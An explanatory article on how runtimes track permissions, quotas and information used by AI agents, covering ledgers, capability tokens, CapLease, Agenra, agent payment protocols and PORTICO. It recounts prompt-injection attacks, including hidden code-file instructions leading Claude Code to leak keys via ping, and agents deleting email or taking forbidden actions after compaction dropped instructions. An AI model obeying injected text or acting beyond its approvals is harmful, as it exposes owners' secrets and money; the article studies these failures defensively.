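# Tracking which data, permissions and tool outputs an AI agent has used and may still use

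## What has to be tracked, and why copying makes it hard

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. The tools let the agent read files, query databases, send messages, run code and pay bills. Most of these actions use things that belong to someone else, usually the person or company the agent works for. The owner often wants to limit that use, for example by allowing only one payment, granting access until Friday, or restricting certain records to one purpose. Software can enforce these limits only if it records what the agent has already used.

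The need for tracking has grown with the number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A growing share of those tools take actions instead of only looking things up.

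### How an agent works

The language model only produces text. At any given moment, it can read only its context, which consists of the user's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. The runtime, which engineers also call a harness, is ordinary software around the model that passes the model's requests to tools and can block them.

In a single step, the runtime sends the context to the model, and the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, for example "send payment" with a payee and an amount. The runtime decides whether to carry out the request and, if so, runs the function. It then adds the result, called the tool output, to the context, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. Surapani and colleagues say software should decide on permission at the tool call, because that is where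 a plan takes effect outside the model.

The runtime also copies text from one place to another, and long tasks depend on this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes the context from three other stores: the full transcript of the session, a memory that persists across sessions, and the files, web pages and programs that make up the agent's environment. When the context grows too long, the runtime compacts it, usually by having a model write a summary that replaces the older text. The runtime may also save notes to memory, or give part of the task to a second agent along with some of the first agent's information.

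### One payment, twenty queries and a salary file

Suppose a company runs an agent as an office assistant. The office manager has allowed it to make one $500 payment to a caterer, run 20 database queries, and read one confidential salary file while it drafts next year's budget. These three limits behave differently once the assistant starts work, though they look similar on paper.

The approval to pay the caterer is a permission. Once the assistant has paid, a checker in the runtime marks the approval as used and rejects the next request. The sentence "you may pay the caterer $500" can be copied into the context, a summary and a memory file without harm, as long as the payment tool relies on the checker's record and not on the sentence. The remaining difficulties are in bookkeeping, such as when a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost.

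The queries are a quantity, so a counter can track them. It starts at 20, the runtime subtracts one for each query, and at zero the database tool stops answering. There must be only one counter, because if the assistant hands work to two other agents and each keeps its own count from 20, the company has in effect allowed 40 queries.

The salary file is information, so it can be copied. The runtime can count how often the assistant opens the file and refuse a second reading, but the first reading has already put the salaries into the context. From there they can pass into a summary, a memory file, another agent's context or the draft budget, and deleting the original removes none of these copies. Even a paraphrase such as "The sales team earns more than the engineers" reveals part of the file without repeating a figure from it.

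Information can still affect an agent's decisions after the runtime deletes its text. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the runtime removed the abandoned text from the request to the model. The server running the model had kept intermediate results computed from that text, as servers commonly do to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these leftover results changed a decision that should have been protected. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every failure. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps such results across an interrupted session, so it is probably not universal, but it shows that searching the visible text is not enough to establish that information is gone.

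### Why the record sits outside the model

The manager's instructions and the assistant's own past requests are all in the context, but the model can't be relied on to keep count from them because they can be lost during compaction. In February 2026, for example, Summer Yue asked the agent program OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent kept deleting mail despite several messages telling it to stop. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog.

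Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this kind of incident experimentally. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a similar inbox task and instruction, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. After compaction, the researchers prompted it to continue without authorizing deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains many of the deletions but not all, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions even with the instruction restated.

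*Governance Decay* (2026) measured the same effect across seven model families. Agents that refused a forbidden action while the policy was in their context performed it once a summary had left the policy out. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept on average only 17% of the side instructions placed in long conversations. This is likely because compaction programs are designed to keep the task moving, so they preserve goals, progress and next steps rather than prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. "Only one payment" and "do not pass the salaries on" are the kind of instructions that summaries tend to lose.

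Wang and colleagues raised retention above 90% by extracting such instructions into a separate list and adding the list back after each compaction. This is a small step towards keeping the record outside the summary, but enforcing a payment limit kept this way would still depend on the model obeying it.

The system also has to track who wrote each piece of text. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. An email falsely claiming that the manager has approved a second payment reaches the model in the same stream of text as the manager's own words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce limits around it. The argument holds even if the model is not malicious, and applies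 equally whether a forbidden request results from an attack, a mistake or a badly chosen goal.

For these reasons, designers usually keep the record in a ledger in the runtime. The ledger is a durable list of what the owner has allowed and what the agent has used. Shah and Kathrotia put active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify, separate from its files, transcript and memory. This separation matters when something goes wrong and the runtime rolls the agent back to an earlier state. If the rollback also restored the ledger, undoing the assistant's last ten steps would bring back the approval it had already used on the caterer.

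Moving the record has a drawback, because a program can enforce only what someone has expressed in a form it can check, and users state their wishes in ordinary language. "One payment of $500" is easy to translate into a rule, but "Use the salaries only for the budget" is harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliably translating such wishes into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

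### Rights that run out

A grant is a recorded decision that an agent may perform a certain kind of action, such as "the assistant may pay this caterer $500, once, before Friday". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out principles for handling grants, including least privilege, which gives every program only the rights its job requires, and complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. A reference monitor, a trusted piece of software that the agent cannot avoid, does the checking. A payment service that reads the ledger before each transfer is one example, provided that the assistant has no other way to move money.

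Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The warning applies to an agent that works for hours. If a runtime looked up the payment grant at nine o'clock and stored the answer, it would still allow a payment at ten, after the assistant had used up the grant. Their paper also contains an early example of a right that runs out, in which a user carries a list of one-time passwords and crosses off each one as it is used.

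A system can store grants as access control lists or as capabilities. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a grid with users or agents along the top and resources down the side. Each row is an access control list, which records who may use one resource, and each column contains the capabilities of one user or agent. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, such as a handle that can only open the salary file for reading. Saltzer and Schroeder called it an "unforgeable ticket".

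Capabilities go back to the shared computers of the 1960s. In one early design, the supervising software kept a list of capabilities for each computation, and a program used a capability by giving its position in the list. Copying that number did no harm because it was useless to a program with a different list. Subramanian and Sengupta want similar protection for authorization tokens, the pieces of data that an agent presents to prove that a grant exists. They keep the tokens and signing keys in a separate module outside the model's context, so the model can request an action but can't repeat the secrets that authorize it.

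In traditional access control, whoever holds a right may use it repeatedly until somebody revokes it. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu argued that this no longer matched how people sold and shared digital goods, and proposed a model in which using a right can change it. Their examples include ten dollars' worth of use, five uses a day, and permission to print twice. The model relies on mutable attributes, which are stored values that an access updates and that are checked in later decisions. The update can come before, during or after the use. If the assistant's runtime subtracts a query from the remaining allowance only after the database has answered, two queries sent together can both go through when only one is left, because both are checked before either is subtracted.

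Logic offers a stricter version of the same idea. In ordinary logic, a fact can be used more than once, so one can derive "A and B" from "A implies B" and "A". Girard (1987) built linear logic by removing two rules, contraction, which lets a proof duplicate an assumption, and weakening, which lets a proof discard one. Each assumption must then be used exactly once unless it is marked "!", which makes it reusable. *A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) illustrates the difference with a cake, which one cannot both keep and eat. If A stands for an unused approval and B for a paid caterer, linear logic blocks the derivation of "the caterer has the money and the approval is still unused".

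Programming languages can apply such rules to values. A linear type requires a program to use a value exactly once. An affine type lets the program use a value at most once, which suits an approval that the assistant may not need. If code passes the same affine payment approval to the payment function twice, the compiler rejects the code before it runs.

Spiwack, Kiss and colleagues (2026) illustrate how these rules treat data with a Haskell function that reads two values from an array, frees the array's memory and returns the values. The compiler guarantees that nothing accesses the array afterwards, but the values' type marks them as unrestricted, so the rest of the program may use them any number of times. An approval is like access to the array, and the salaries are like the values read from it.

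### Information after its release

Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for control that continues after someone has received the data. Their example was a taxpayer who shows income records to an adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They reported that few computer systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

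A year later, Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* formulated the problem mathematically. She observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where its information may go next. Her model gives each object a security class and defines which classes may flow into which others. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, medical information may enter a file only if the file's class includes "medical". Under modest assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class at or above both. A result that draws on two sources is given that class.

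Denning also showed that information can move without anyone copying it. If b is nonzero before a program runs "if a = 0 then set b to 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program did not change b. Similarly, an assistant that declines to book an expensive venue after reading the salary file may reveal something about the file's contents.

A label is a mark that such a system attaches to data to record how secret the data is and how far to trust its source. The salary file might be labeled "confidential, from payroll". Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or a permission came from and what it contributed to, such as a link from a line in the draft budget back to the reading of the salary file at 10:14. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the history of permissions separate from the history of information, and checking both at each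 tool call. Both matter for an email inbox, because the assistant needs a grant to read it and strangers can leave text there for the assistant to find.

Labels are easier to maintain in a conventional program than in an agent. Denning's analysis follows values from one variable to the next, whereas a language model mixes everything in its context. If the salary file and the caterer's menu are both there, any sentence the model writes could depend on either. The runtime can label all the output confidential to be safe, but then the assistant cannot send the lunch order. Labels also get lost when agents merge old memories. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, some claims survived without the restrictions on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that had followed this loss.

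A weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how information can escape through permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that instructions hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run "ping", a command for testing network connections, on an address that contained the keys. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ping didn't need approval. Once the agent had read the keys, the remaining defence was to control every route by which data could leave, including those that looked harmless. The alternative is to keep the secret out of the agent's context from the start, because software alone cannot limit someone to reading data once if they are free to copy it.

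## A payment approved once and made twice

If the runtime marks only the authorization token as used, and not the approval behind it, the office assistant can still pay the caterer twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can make an approved $500 transfer twice without reusing a token. The paper calls this failure semantic replay and introduces CapLease, a system to prevent it.

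### How the second payment happens

A user confirms a $500 transfer. The issuer, the part of the runtime that creates authorization tokens, creates a single-use token for the transfer. The agent presents the token, the bank sends the money, and the issuer records the token as used. The bank's acknowledgement then gets lost on the way back, perhaps because a connection drops. The agent's context now contains a payment request with no reply, just as it would if the payment had failed.

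The agent asks to make the payment again. The issuer's record covers only the first authorization token, so the issuer treats this as a new request and creates a second token. The second token hasn't been used, so the bank accepts it and sends another $500.

An agent has good reason to ask again, because one that never retried would leave some bills unpaid. But when a call times out, the caller cannot tell whether the operation took effect. As Xu and colleagues note, Birrell and Nelson described this problem in 1984 for programs that call functions on other computers.

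Semantic replay can also start when the agent revises its plan after an unclear reply, or hands the job to a second agent that requests its own authorization token. Two workers may request the same payment at once, or the runtime may crash and restart with the payment half done. Prompt injection can cause a repeat too, for instance when the agent reads on a web page that the payment failed.

### What the user approved

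To catch the repeat, the issuer needs a record of the approval that stays the same however many authorization tokens it creates. Xu and colleagues call this the authorization instance and define it as three items:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here the action σ consists of the user's identity, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. In the caterer example, these are the office manager, a transfer, the amount and payee, and the company account. The confirmation e is the specific occasion when the manager saw and approved those details. The budget b is the number of times the agent may perform the action, in this case one.

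The definition must include the confirmation because the company may want to pay the same caterer $500 again next month. The action would be identical, but the manager would confirm it again, which creates a new authorization instance. A ledger that stored only the action would either block next month's payment or allow a duplicate of this month's.

The definition leaves out which agent makes the payment and in which session. CapLease stores those details separately and uses them to restrict who may use the approval and where. Changing them does not create a new approval, so restarting the assistant does not restore its right to pay.

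Xu and colleagues then set three bounds, which must hold throughout a run of the agent:

- **Issuing:** the issuer makes at most b uses available.
- **Admission:** the runtime lets at most b uses through to the tool.
- **Effects:** at most b effects occur in the outside world.

Each bound can fail even when the one before it holds. An issuer might create one approval, but the runtime could still admit two payments if two workers checked the approval at the same time. The runtime might also admit only one payment but send it to the bank again after a crash.

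### Issued, Prepared and Committed

CapLease enforces the first bound by keeping its ledger in a database that accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation. When the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, the issuer finds the existing record and returns it without adding to the budget. This works only if the confirmation keeps the same identifier. If the confirmation screen generated a new identifier each time it reloaded, the ledger could record one decision by the manager as two approvals.

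Each use in the budget is a slot in the ledger, and a slot moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The approval exists and the agent has not yet used it.
2. **Prepared.** The runtime has claimed the slot for a payment. It does this before contacting the bank, in a single indivisible step that succeeds only if the slot is still Issued. If eight workers try at the same moment, at most one succeeds.
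3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt, and the ledger has checked that it matches the claimed slot.

When the ledger moves a slot to Prepared, it creates an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. CapLease computes the key by hashing the record's number, the slot's number and the tool's name into a short fingerprint. None of these inputs changes between attempts, so every retry carries the same key.

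In the $500 case, the first attempt moves the slot to Prepared and the bank sends the money. The bank's acknowledgement is lost, so the slot stays Prepared. When the agent requests the payment again, the runtime resumes that slot and sends the bank the same request with the same key. The bank finds the key among the requests it has already processed and returns the original result without sending the money again. The ledger checks the receipt and marks the slot Committed.

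The same ledger also handles cancellation and delegation. The manager can stop the payment by cancelling while the slot is Issued, but not once it is Prepared. If the assistant delegates the payment to another agent, the delegation uses or reserves part of the original budget, so the two agents cannot each pay.

### Why the bank has to cooperate

The ledger and the bank are separate systems, and the runtime generally cannot update both in one indivisible step. If the runtime crashes just after contacting the bank, the ledger shows Prepared whether or not the money has moved. If the bank ignores idempotency keys, the runtime can then retry and risk paying twice, or stop and risk not paying at all. A more careful ledger would not help, because the runtime would still have to learn from the bank whether the money moved. The bank could answer reliably only if it had stored something that tied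 the transfer to this approval, which is most of what an idempotency key provides.

The formal guarantee has the same limit. Xu and colleagues show that the bounds on issuing and admission hold if the ledger is durable and nobody can roll it back, if confirmations have stable identifiers, and if the system correctly recognises equivalent actions and authenticates the parties. The bound on effects needs the further assumption that the outside service honours the key. With that assumption, the three counts form a chain:

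effects ≤ admissions ≤ uses issued ≤ b

Without it, the first inequality can fail. The researchers killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve failure points, and found no duplicate effects when the service honoured the key. With a service that ignored the key, crashes between the effect and the receipt produced duplicates. An agent that pays by filling in a web form may have nowhere to put a key, and its owner then gets the weaker guarantee.

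### How often agents ask again

To measure how often agents repeat a request, Xu and colleagues took 282 high-risk actions and gave agents one of four uncertain outcomes after each. They used models from three families and ran every combination three times, making 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| Outcome the agent faced | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
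|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The average for each model family was between 36% and 44%, so choosing a different model would probably not remove the problem. Agents repeated actions most often after a lost acknowledgement, when the action had already succeeded. These figures cover only what agents do once an outcome is uncertain. Without also knowing how often acknowledgements get lost in ordinary use, a company can't use them to estimate how many duplicate payments to expect.

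An issuer that tracked only individual authorization tokens did not stop these requests, because it rejected every reused token but created a new one for every equivalent request.

The researchers also compared nine arrangements on 282 workflows, each testing for four failures. "Authority check only" checks that an action fits the user's task and the company's policy, but does not count uses. "Counting only" does the reverse. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems for deciding which actions an agent may perform, and SUDP is a protocol for using secrets on an agent's behalf. The table gives the percentage of workflows in which each failure occurred.

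| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | New authorization token for a used approval | Same authorization accepted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Authority check only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 11.0 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PACT | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 |
| AIRGuard | 1.1 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
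| Authority check with CapLease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server Ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard score 100 because they decide whether an action is acceptable, and a second $500 payment to the same caterer looks as acceptable as the first. The scores do not mean that these systems work badly, but a company that installed one of them would still need something to count how many times each approval has been used.

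CapLease's zeros partly result from its design, since a database that forbids duplicate records should block duplicates. The tests of simultaneous requests are more informative, because counters often go wrong under those conditions. The researchers ran 28,200 races between a revocation and a payment, divided between CapLease and Server Ledger, and found no violations. They also tested budgets of one, two, five and ten uses. Agents could spend every legitimate budget in full, so the system was not safe only because it refused too much.

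### A plain database does as well

Server Ledger, the last row of the table, is the researchers' comparison system. CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document that lists the terms of the approval, while Server Ledger keeps the terms on the server and gives it only an authenticated reference to them. Both use the same records and three states, and they prevented replay equally well in every test.

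The signed document therefore adds nothing to replay protection when one central server keeps the ledger. A company with a single authorization server could instead use an ordinary database with a uniqueness rule. The document may still be useful when different organisations run different parts of a system, because each can inspect the terms for itself. The process is also fast, taking 0.92 milliseconds on average from Issued to Committed in the prototype.

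Agents are more likely to finish a task safely when the runtime explains why it refused an action. In a test on 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed nine when the runtime only blocked the action, 37 when it returned a structured explanation, and 55 when it also guided them to use the explanation to plan again. For example, an assistant told that "this approval has already been used to pay the caterer" can move on to its next task, while one that sees only an error may keep looking for another way to pay.

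### When the trusted inputs are wrong

A ledger can count payments correctly and still allow one that nobody wanted, because it relies on other software to describe the action and establish who approved it. Xu and colleagues tested this by corrupting one trusted input at a time across 9,584 security cases. With uncorrupted inputs, no unsafe actions went through. When they marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 unsafe actions went through, or 97%. Giving text from outside sources the user's authority let through 9,020, and leaving out the organisation's policy let through 141.

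Signing the inputs does not prevent these failures. A signature shows that nobody has altered a tool's description since its author signed it, but the description may have been wrong from the start. The count can be correct even if the lunch was cancelled after the manager approved the payment.

Recognising a repeat is another source of error. Two tool calls may describe the same payment differently, for example with the fields in a different order or under different names. The system has to treat them as one action without merging payments that differ. In a test on 27 high-risk tools, rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. They did not merge any of the 324 pairs of calls that had different effects. CapLease rejects calls that it can't classify, so an unusual but legitimate payment may need human attention.

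### Charging for the attempt

Another way to handle a lost acknowledgement is to count the attempt itself as a use of the permission and never restore that use. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) takes this approach. It presents a language for writing agents' permissions, and the program that enforces them is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. In the main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report only once.

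Agenra counts the email against the agent's quota before the mail tool runs, and does not restore the quota if the tool fails. A reviewer can also issue a permit for one exact call, which Agenra likewise uses up before the tool runs. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent tries to send the report again, Agenra rejects the request whether or not the first email was sent. The mail server doesn't have to support idempotency keys.

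This is a disadvantage when the first attempt really did fail, because Alice receives nothing and the agent has no permit or quota left to try again. The reviewer would have to issue a new permit, and someone would also have to raise the quota, which is a separate limit. Shivakumar and colleagues tested having the application set the quota to two from the start. Every legitimate workflow still worked, but a second email with its own permit could now go out, even though the original instruction was to send the report once.

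| | CapLease | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| After an uncertain outcome | Retries under the same approval | Treats the approval as used |
| Needed from the outside service | Must honour idempotency keys | No idempotency support |
| If the first attempt failed | The retry can complete the action | Someone must grant permission again |

The two systems also differ in what they treat as the same action. An Agenra permit applies to the particular stored values the reviewer saw, so if the agent produces the summary again, it needs a new permit even if the text is identical. This makes an approval hard to transfer to something the reviewer never checked. CapLease has to recognise a repeat even when the agent words the request differently, so it compares actions by their effects.

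For the caterer, CapLease's approach is more convenient if the bank supports idempotency keys. Agenra's suits actions where a duplicate is worse than a delay and the outside service can't recognise repeats. A third approach is to refund failed attempts, as Dyad, an open-source AI app builder, does with its quota of free messages. A mistaken refund in Dyad gives the user one extra message. A payment system could safely refund an attempt only if it could confirm that no money had moved, and a lost acknowledgement leaves that uncertain.

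Agenra also deals with a problem that arises only when permissions run out. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system lists the permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra counts each deletion against the first matching permission that has any quota left, so deleting A now uses up the widened permission and blocks the legitimate deletion of B. The agent can also delete A twice, once under each permission, which was forbidden before the change.

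A better rule for choosing which permission to count a request against can't always avoid this. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent asks to delete A. If the system counts the request against the first permission, a later request for B will fail, and if it counts it against the second, a later request for C will fail. The system has to choose before the agent makes its next request. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check changes to permissions before anyone installs them. In a test with 51 changes, their checks approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. They wrote the test changes themselves, so the result may not carry over to the changes companies make in practice. Their proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

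### Limits in current payment standards

Two published standards let agents buy things within limits. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The other is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which covers purchases made through ChatGPT, among other uses.

In AP2, the user's permission is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates checkout mandates, which show the merchant what the agent may buy, from payment mandates, which show the payment companies what it may pay. The user approves either kind on a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved.

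A closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase with a known price. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent may make while the user is away. When the agent finds something that meets the conditions, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates. The merchant and the payment companies then check the closed mandate against the conditions in the open one.

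AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible conditions, which include a range for the amount, the allowed merchants, the allowed cards or accounts, and the earliest and latest dates for payment. The office manager could set a maximum of $500, name the caterer as the only payee and require payment by Friday. In the specification's example, an open mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent uses it to buy shoes for $199. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task.

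A payment company can read the mandates to check the amount, merchant and date, but not how many times a mandate has been used, because a mandate looks the same after a purchase as before it. AP2 lets users permit recurring payments, with limits on the number of payments and the total spent. According to the payment mandate specification, checking these limits requires tracking earlier use.

AP2 also covers agents that try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the agent to sign overlapping closed mandates unless it has received receipts rejecting the earlier ones. Card providers, payment networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. The binding duty therefore falls on the agent, even though AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection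 and tells designers to treat every language model as a potential attacker.

Strangely, the wording assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This may be a drafting error. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code could check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If the runtime holds the key and checks a ledger before each signature, this resembles CapLease's step from Issued to Prepared. If the model can use the key freely, only the payment companies' optional checks can prevent a second purchase.

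Under these rules, an agent that loses the acknowledgement of a payment has neither a success receipt nor a rejection. It isn't allowed to sign another closed mandate for a new purchase, so the company avoids a second payment, but the agent has to wait until somebody finds out what happened. When a success receipt arrives, the agent narrows the open mandate, often so much that it can't use the mandate again.

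The Agentic Commerce Protocol relies on an authorization token, called a payment token, that stands in for the buyer's card. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the steps. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out. OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits, called an allowance, to the merchant's payment processor, which returns a payment token. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to take the payment. The allowance specifies a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. It also has a field for the type of use, whose only permitted value is "one_time".

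OpenAI can attach an idempotency key when it asks the processor for a payment token. If a request reuses a key with different details, the processor returns an error. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's reference, *Delegate payment*, lists the key as optional and describes it as a way to prevent duplicate tokens when a request is retried. The key therefore protects the step where the issuer in the $500 example went wrong, as long as each retry carries the same one. A retry with a new key could produce a second payment token for the same purchase. Both tokens would name the same checkout session, so a merchant that completes each session only once would still charge the buyer only once.

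| Limit | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Range for each payment, with an optional total for recurring ones | Maximum amount in one currency |
| Merchant | List of allowed merchants | One merchant |
| Expiry | Optional, with a short period recommended for open mandates | Required |
| Number of uses | One purchase, unless the user allows recurring payments | One |
| Protection against repeats | Agent must wait for a rejection before signing again; payment companies may reject overlaps | Optional idempotency key when creating the payment token |

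A payment company could enforce the single use itself if it could recognise an open mandate it had seen before. The signed part of an open mandate does not change between purchases, so a card provider could record that part and refuse any second purchase that reaches it under the same mandate. The fingerprint that AP2 requires in each closed mandate is not reliable for this, because it covers the details the agent chose to reveal as well as the open mandate. Under AP2, agents should reveal only what each purchase needs, so two purchases under one open mandate can have different fingerprints.

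## A coding agent that keeps access after it needs it

A ledger can limit a payment approval by counting its uses. Counting works less well for file access, because nobody knows in advance how many times a coding agent will have to read or edit a file to repair a program. The owner usually knows what the access is for, so ending the access when that task ends makes more sense.

Coding agents often receive broad access at the start of a task and keep all of it until the end, including access to files they needed for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for temporary access that an agent can still use after the subtask that justified it has ended. This leftover access does no harm by itself but becomes dangerous when the agent later makes a mistake or encounters a prompt injection. Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, is a reference monitor that withdraws such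 access during the task.

### One change in two files

Suppose an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. The setting starts in one file, src/api.py, and must also reach a second file, src/serialization.py. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract, which PORTICO turns into rules. The contract has four parts:

- **Initial capabilities.** The agent may read and edit the API file and its test file, and run the tests for them.
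- **Grant rules.** If the agent asks, it may also read and edit the serialization file and read that file's tests.
- **Closure events.** This extra access ends when the tests pass, when the subtask is complete, or when the task moves to a new phase.
- **Prohibitions.** The agent may never read the project's packaging notes, change its list of required software or use the network.

The task then runs as follows:

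1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the test command.
2. It tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for access to the serialization file. The request matches a grant rule, so PORTICO issues a grant and adds new handles to the options the agent sees at its next step.
4. The agent reads and edits the serialization file through its handle.
5. PORTICO runs the tests and they pass. It closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options.
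6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

A handle is a short reference such as "g0001:r1". PORTICO itself stores the task, file, permitted action and episode that each handle stands for. An episode is the period during which the grant is open. Once it ends, the handle no longer works, even if the agent has saved a copy in its notes. The agent can't get around this by typing the file's path, because the tools open files only through live handles. Shell commands are harder to control, since one command can touch many files. PORTICO works out which files and network addresses a command would use, and refuses commands it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them.

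The model can request a grant, but nothing it writes can create, extend or close one. If it writes "subgoal complete", PORTICO logs that as untrusted text. Closing a grant requires evidence from outside the model, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself. Reopening access after a closure also requires outside evidence, such as a person approving it again or the software managing the task starting a new phase.

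PORTICO applies any pending closure before it checks the agent's next request, and in the experiments it handled one request at a time. If an agent makes several calls at once, however, PORTICO might permit an edit just before the grant closes, and the edit might take effect just after it has closed. To prevent this, the system would have to check the handle again immediately before changing the file.

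### The contents stay in the context

Revocation doesn't remove the serialization file's name or contents from the agent's context. After step 6, the agent can still describe the file, quote it, or copy parts of it into the API file, which it is still allowed to edit. Santos-Grueiro warns against treating revocation as if it erased the model's memory.

Revoking an agent's right to edit a file is more effective than revoking its right to read it. An agent that remembers every line still can't change the file once it loses edit access. Losing read access doesn't remove what the agent has already read, as with the office assistant's salary file. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent repairing the code that displays pages may read a note while it inspects the problem. PORTICO later refuses a second reading, which mainly keeps the agent from seeing later versions of the note or recovering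 details that have dropped out of its context.

### The same system without revocation

To measure the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never closed a grant. Both gave the agent the same initial access and the same extra access at the same moment. Each completed all ten runs, and they made the same decisions until PORTICO closed the grant. When the agent then tried to use its old access, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the comparison system permitted it in all ten.

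The comparison system's result is unsurprising because it had no way to refuse. The more useful finding is that a system can correctly identify which access an agent needs and still leave that access open too long. Revoking access did not prevent the agent from finishing any of these ten runs.

A second test covered actions that could do damage: writing to files, altering version-control data and sending data over a network to fake addresses. In six cases, a live model used its access once as intended and then received a planted instruction to use it again. The system without revocation carried out all six unwanted actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

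PORTICO also hides options that the agent may not currently use. To test whether hiding them matters, Santos-Grueiro built a third system that enforced the same rules, including revocation, but let the agent propose a much wider range of actions. Over 20 runs, neither PORTICO nor the third system carried out a forbidden action, because both refused the forbidden proposals. The number of blocked proposals doesn't show that hiding options reliably reduces forbidden attempts. PORTICO blocked 67 and the third system blocked 84, but the system without revocation blocked only 60. On eight other tasks, PORTICO blocked 48 and the third system blocked 39.

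The experiments are small, and most used a single model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on code repositories that Santos-Grueiro built for the purpose. He also ran 14 tasks once each on real Python projects such as Flask and Requests. PORTICO completed all 14, but so did every system he compared it with. These runs show that the mechanism works on real projects, but not that it improves safety.

### Mistakes in the contract

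PORTICO enforces the contract as written, including any mistakes. When Santos-Grueiro removed the grant rule from the timeout task, the agent could not do the work in the second file, and when he wrote a rule that wrongly covered a note, PORTICO allowed the violation. In the main experiments, the same contract also determined what counted as a violation, so PORTICO's score of zero violations shows that it followed the contracts, but not that the contracts were right. The tests of reuse after closure are stronger evidence on this point, because he scored many of them against separate files that PORTICO never read.

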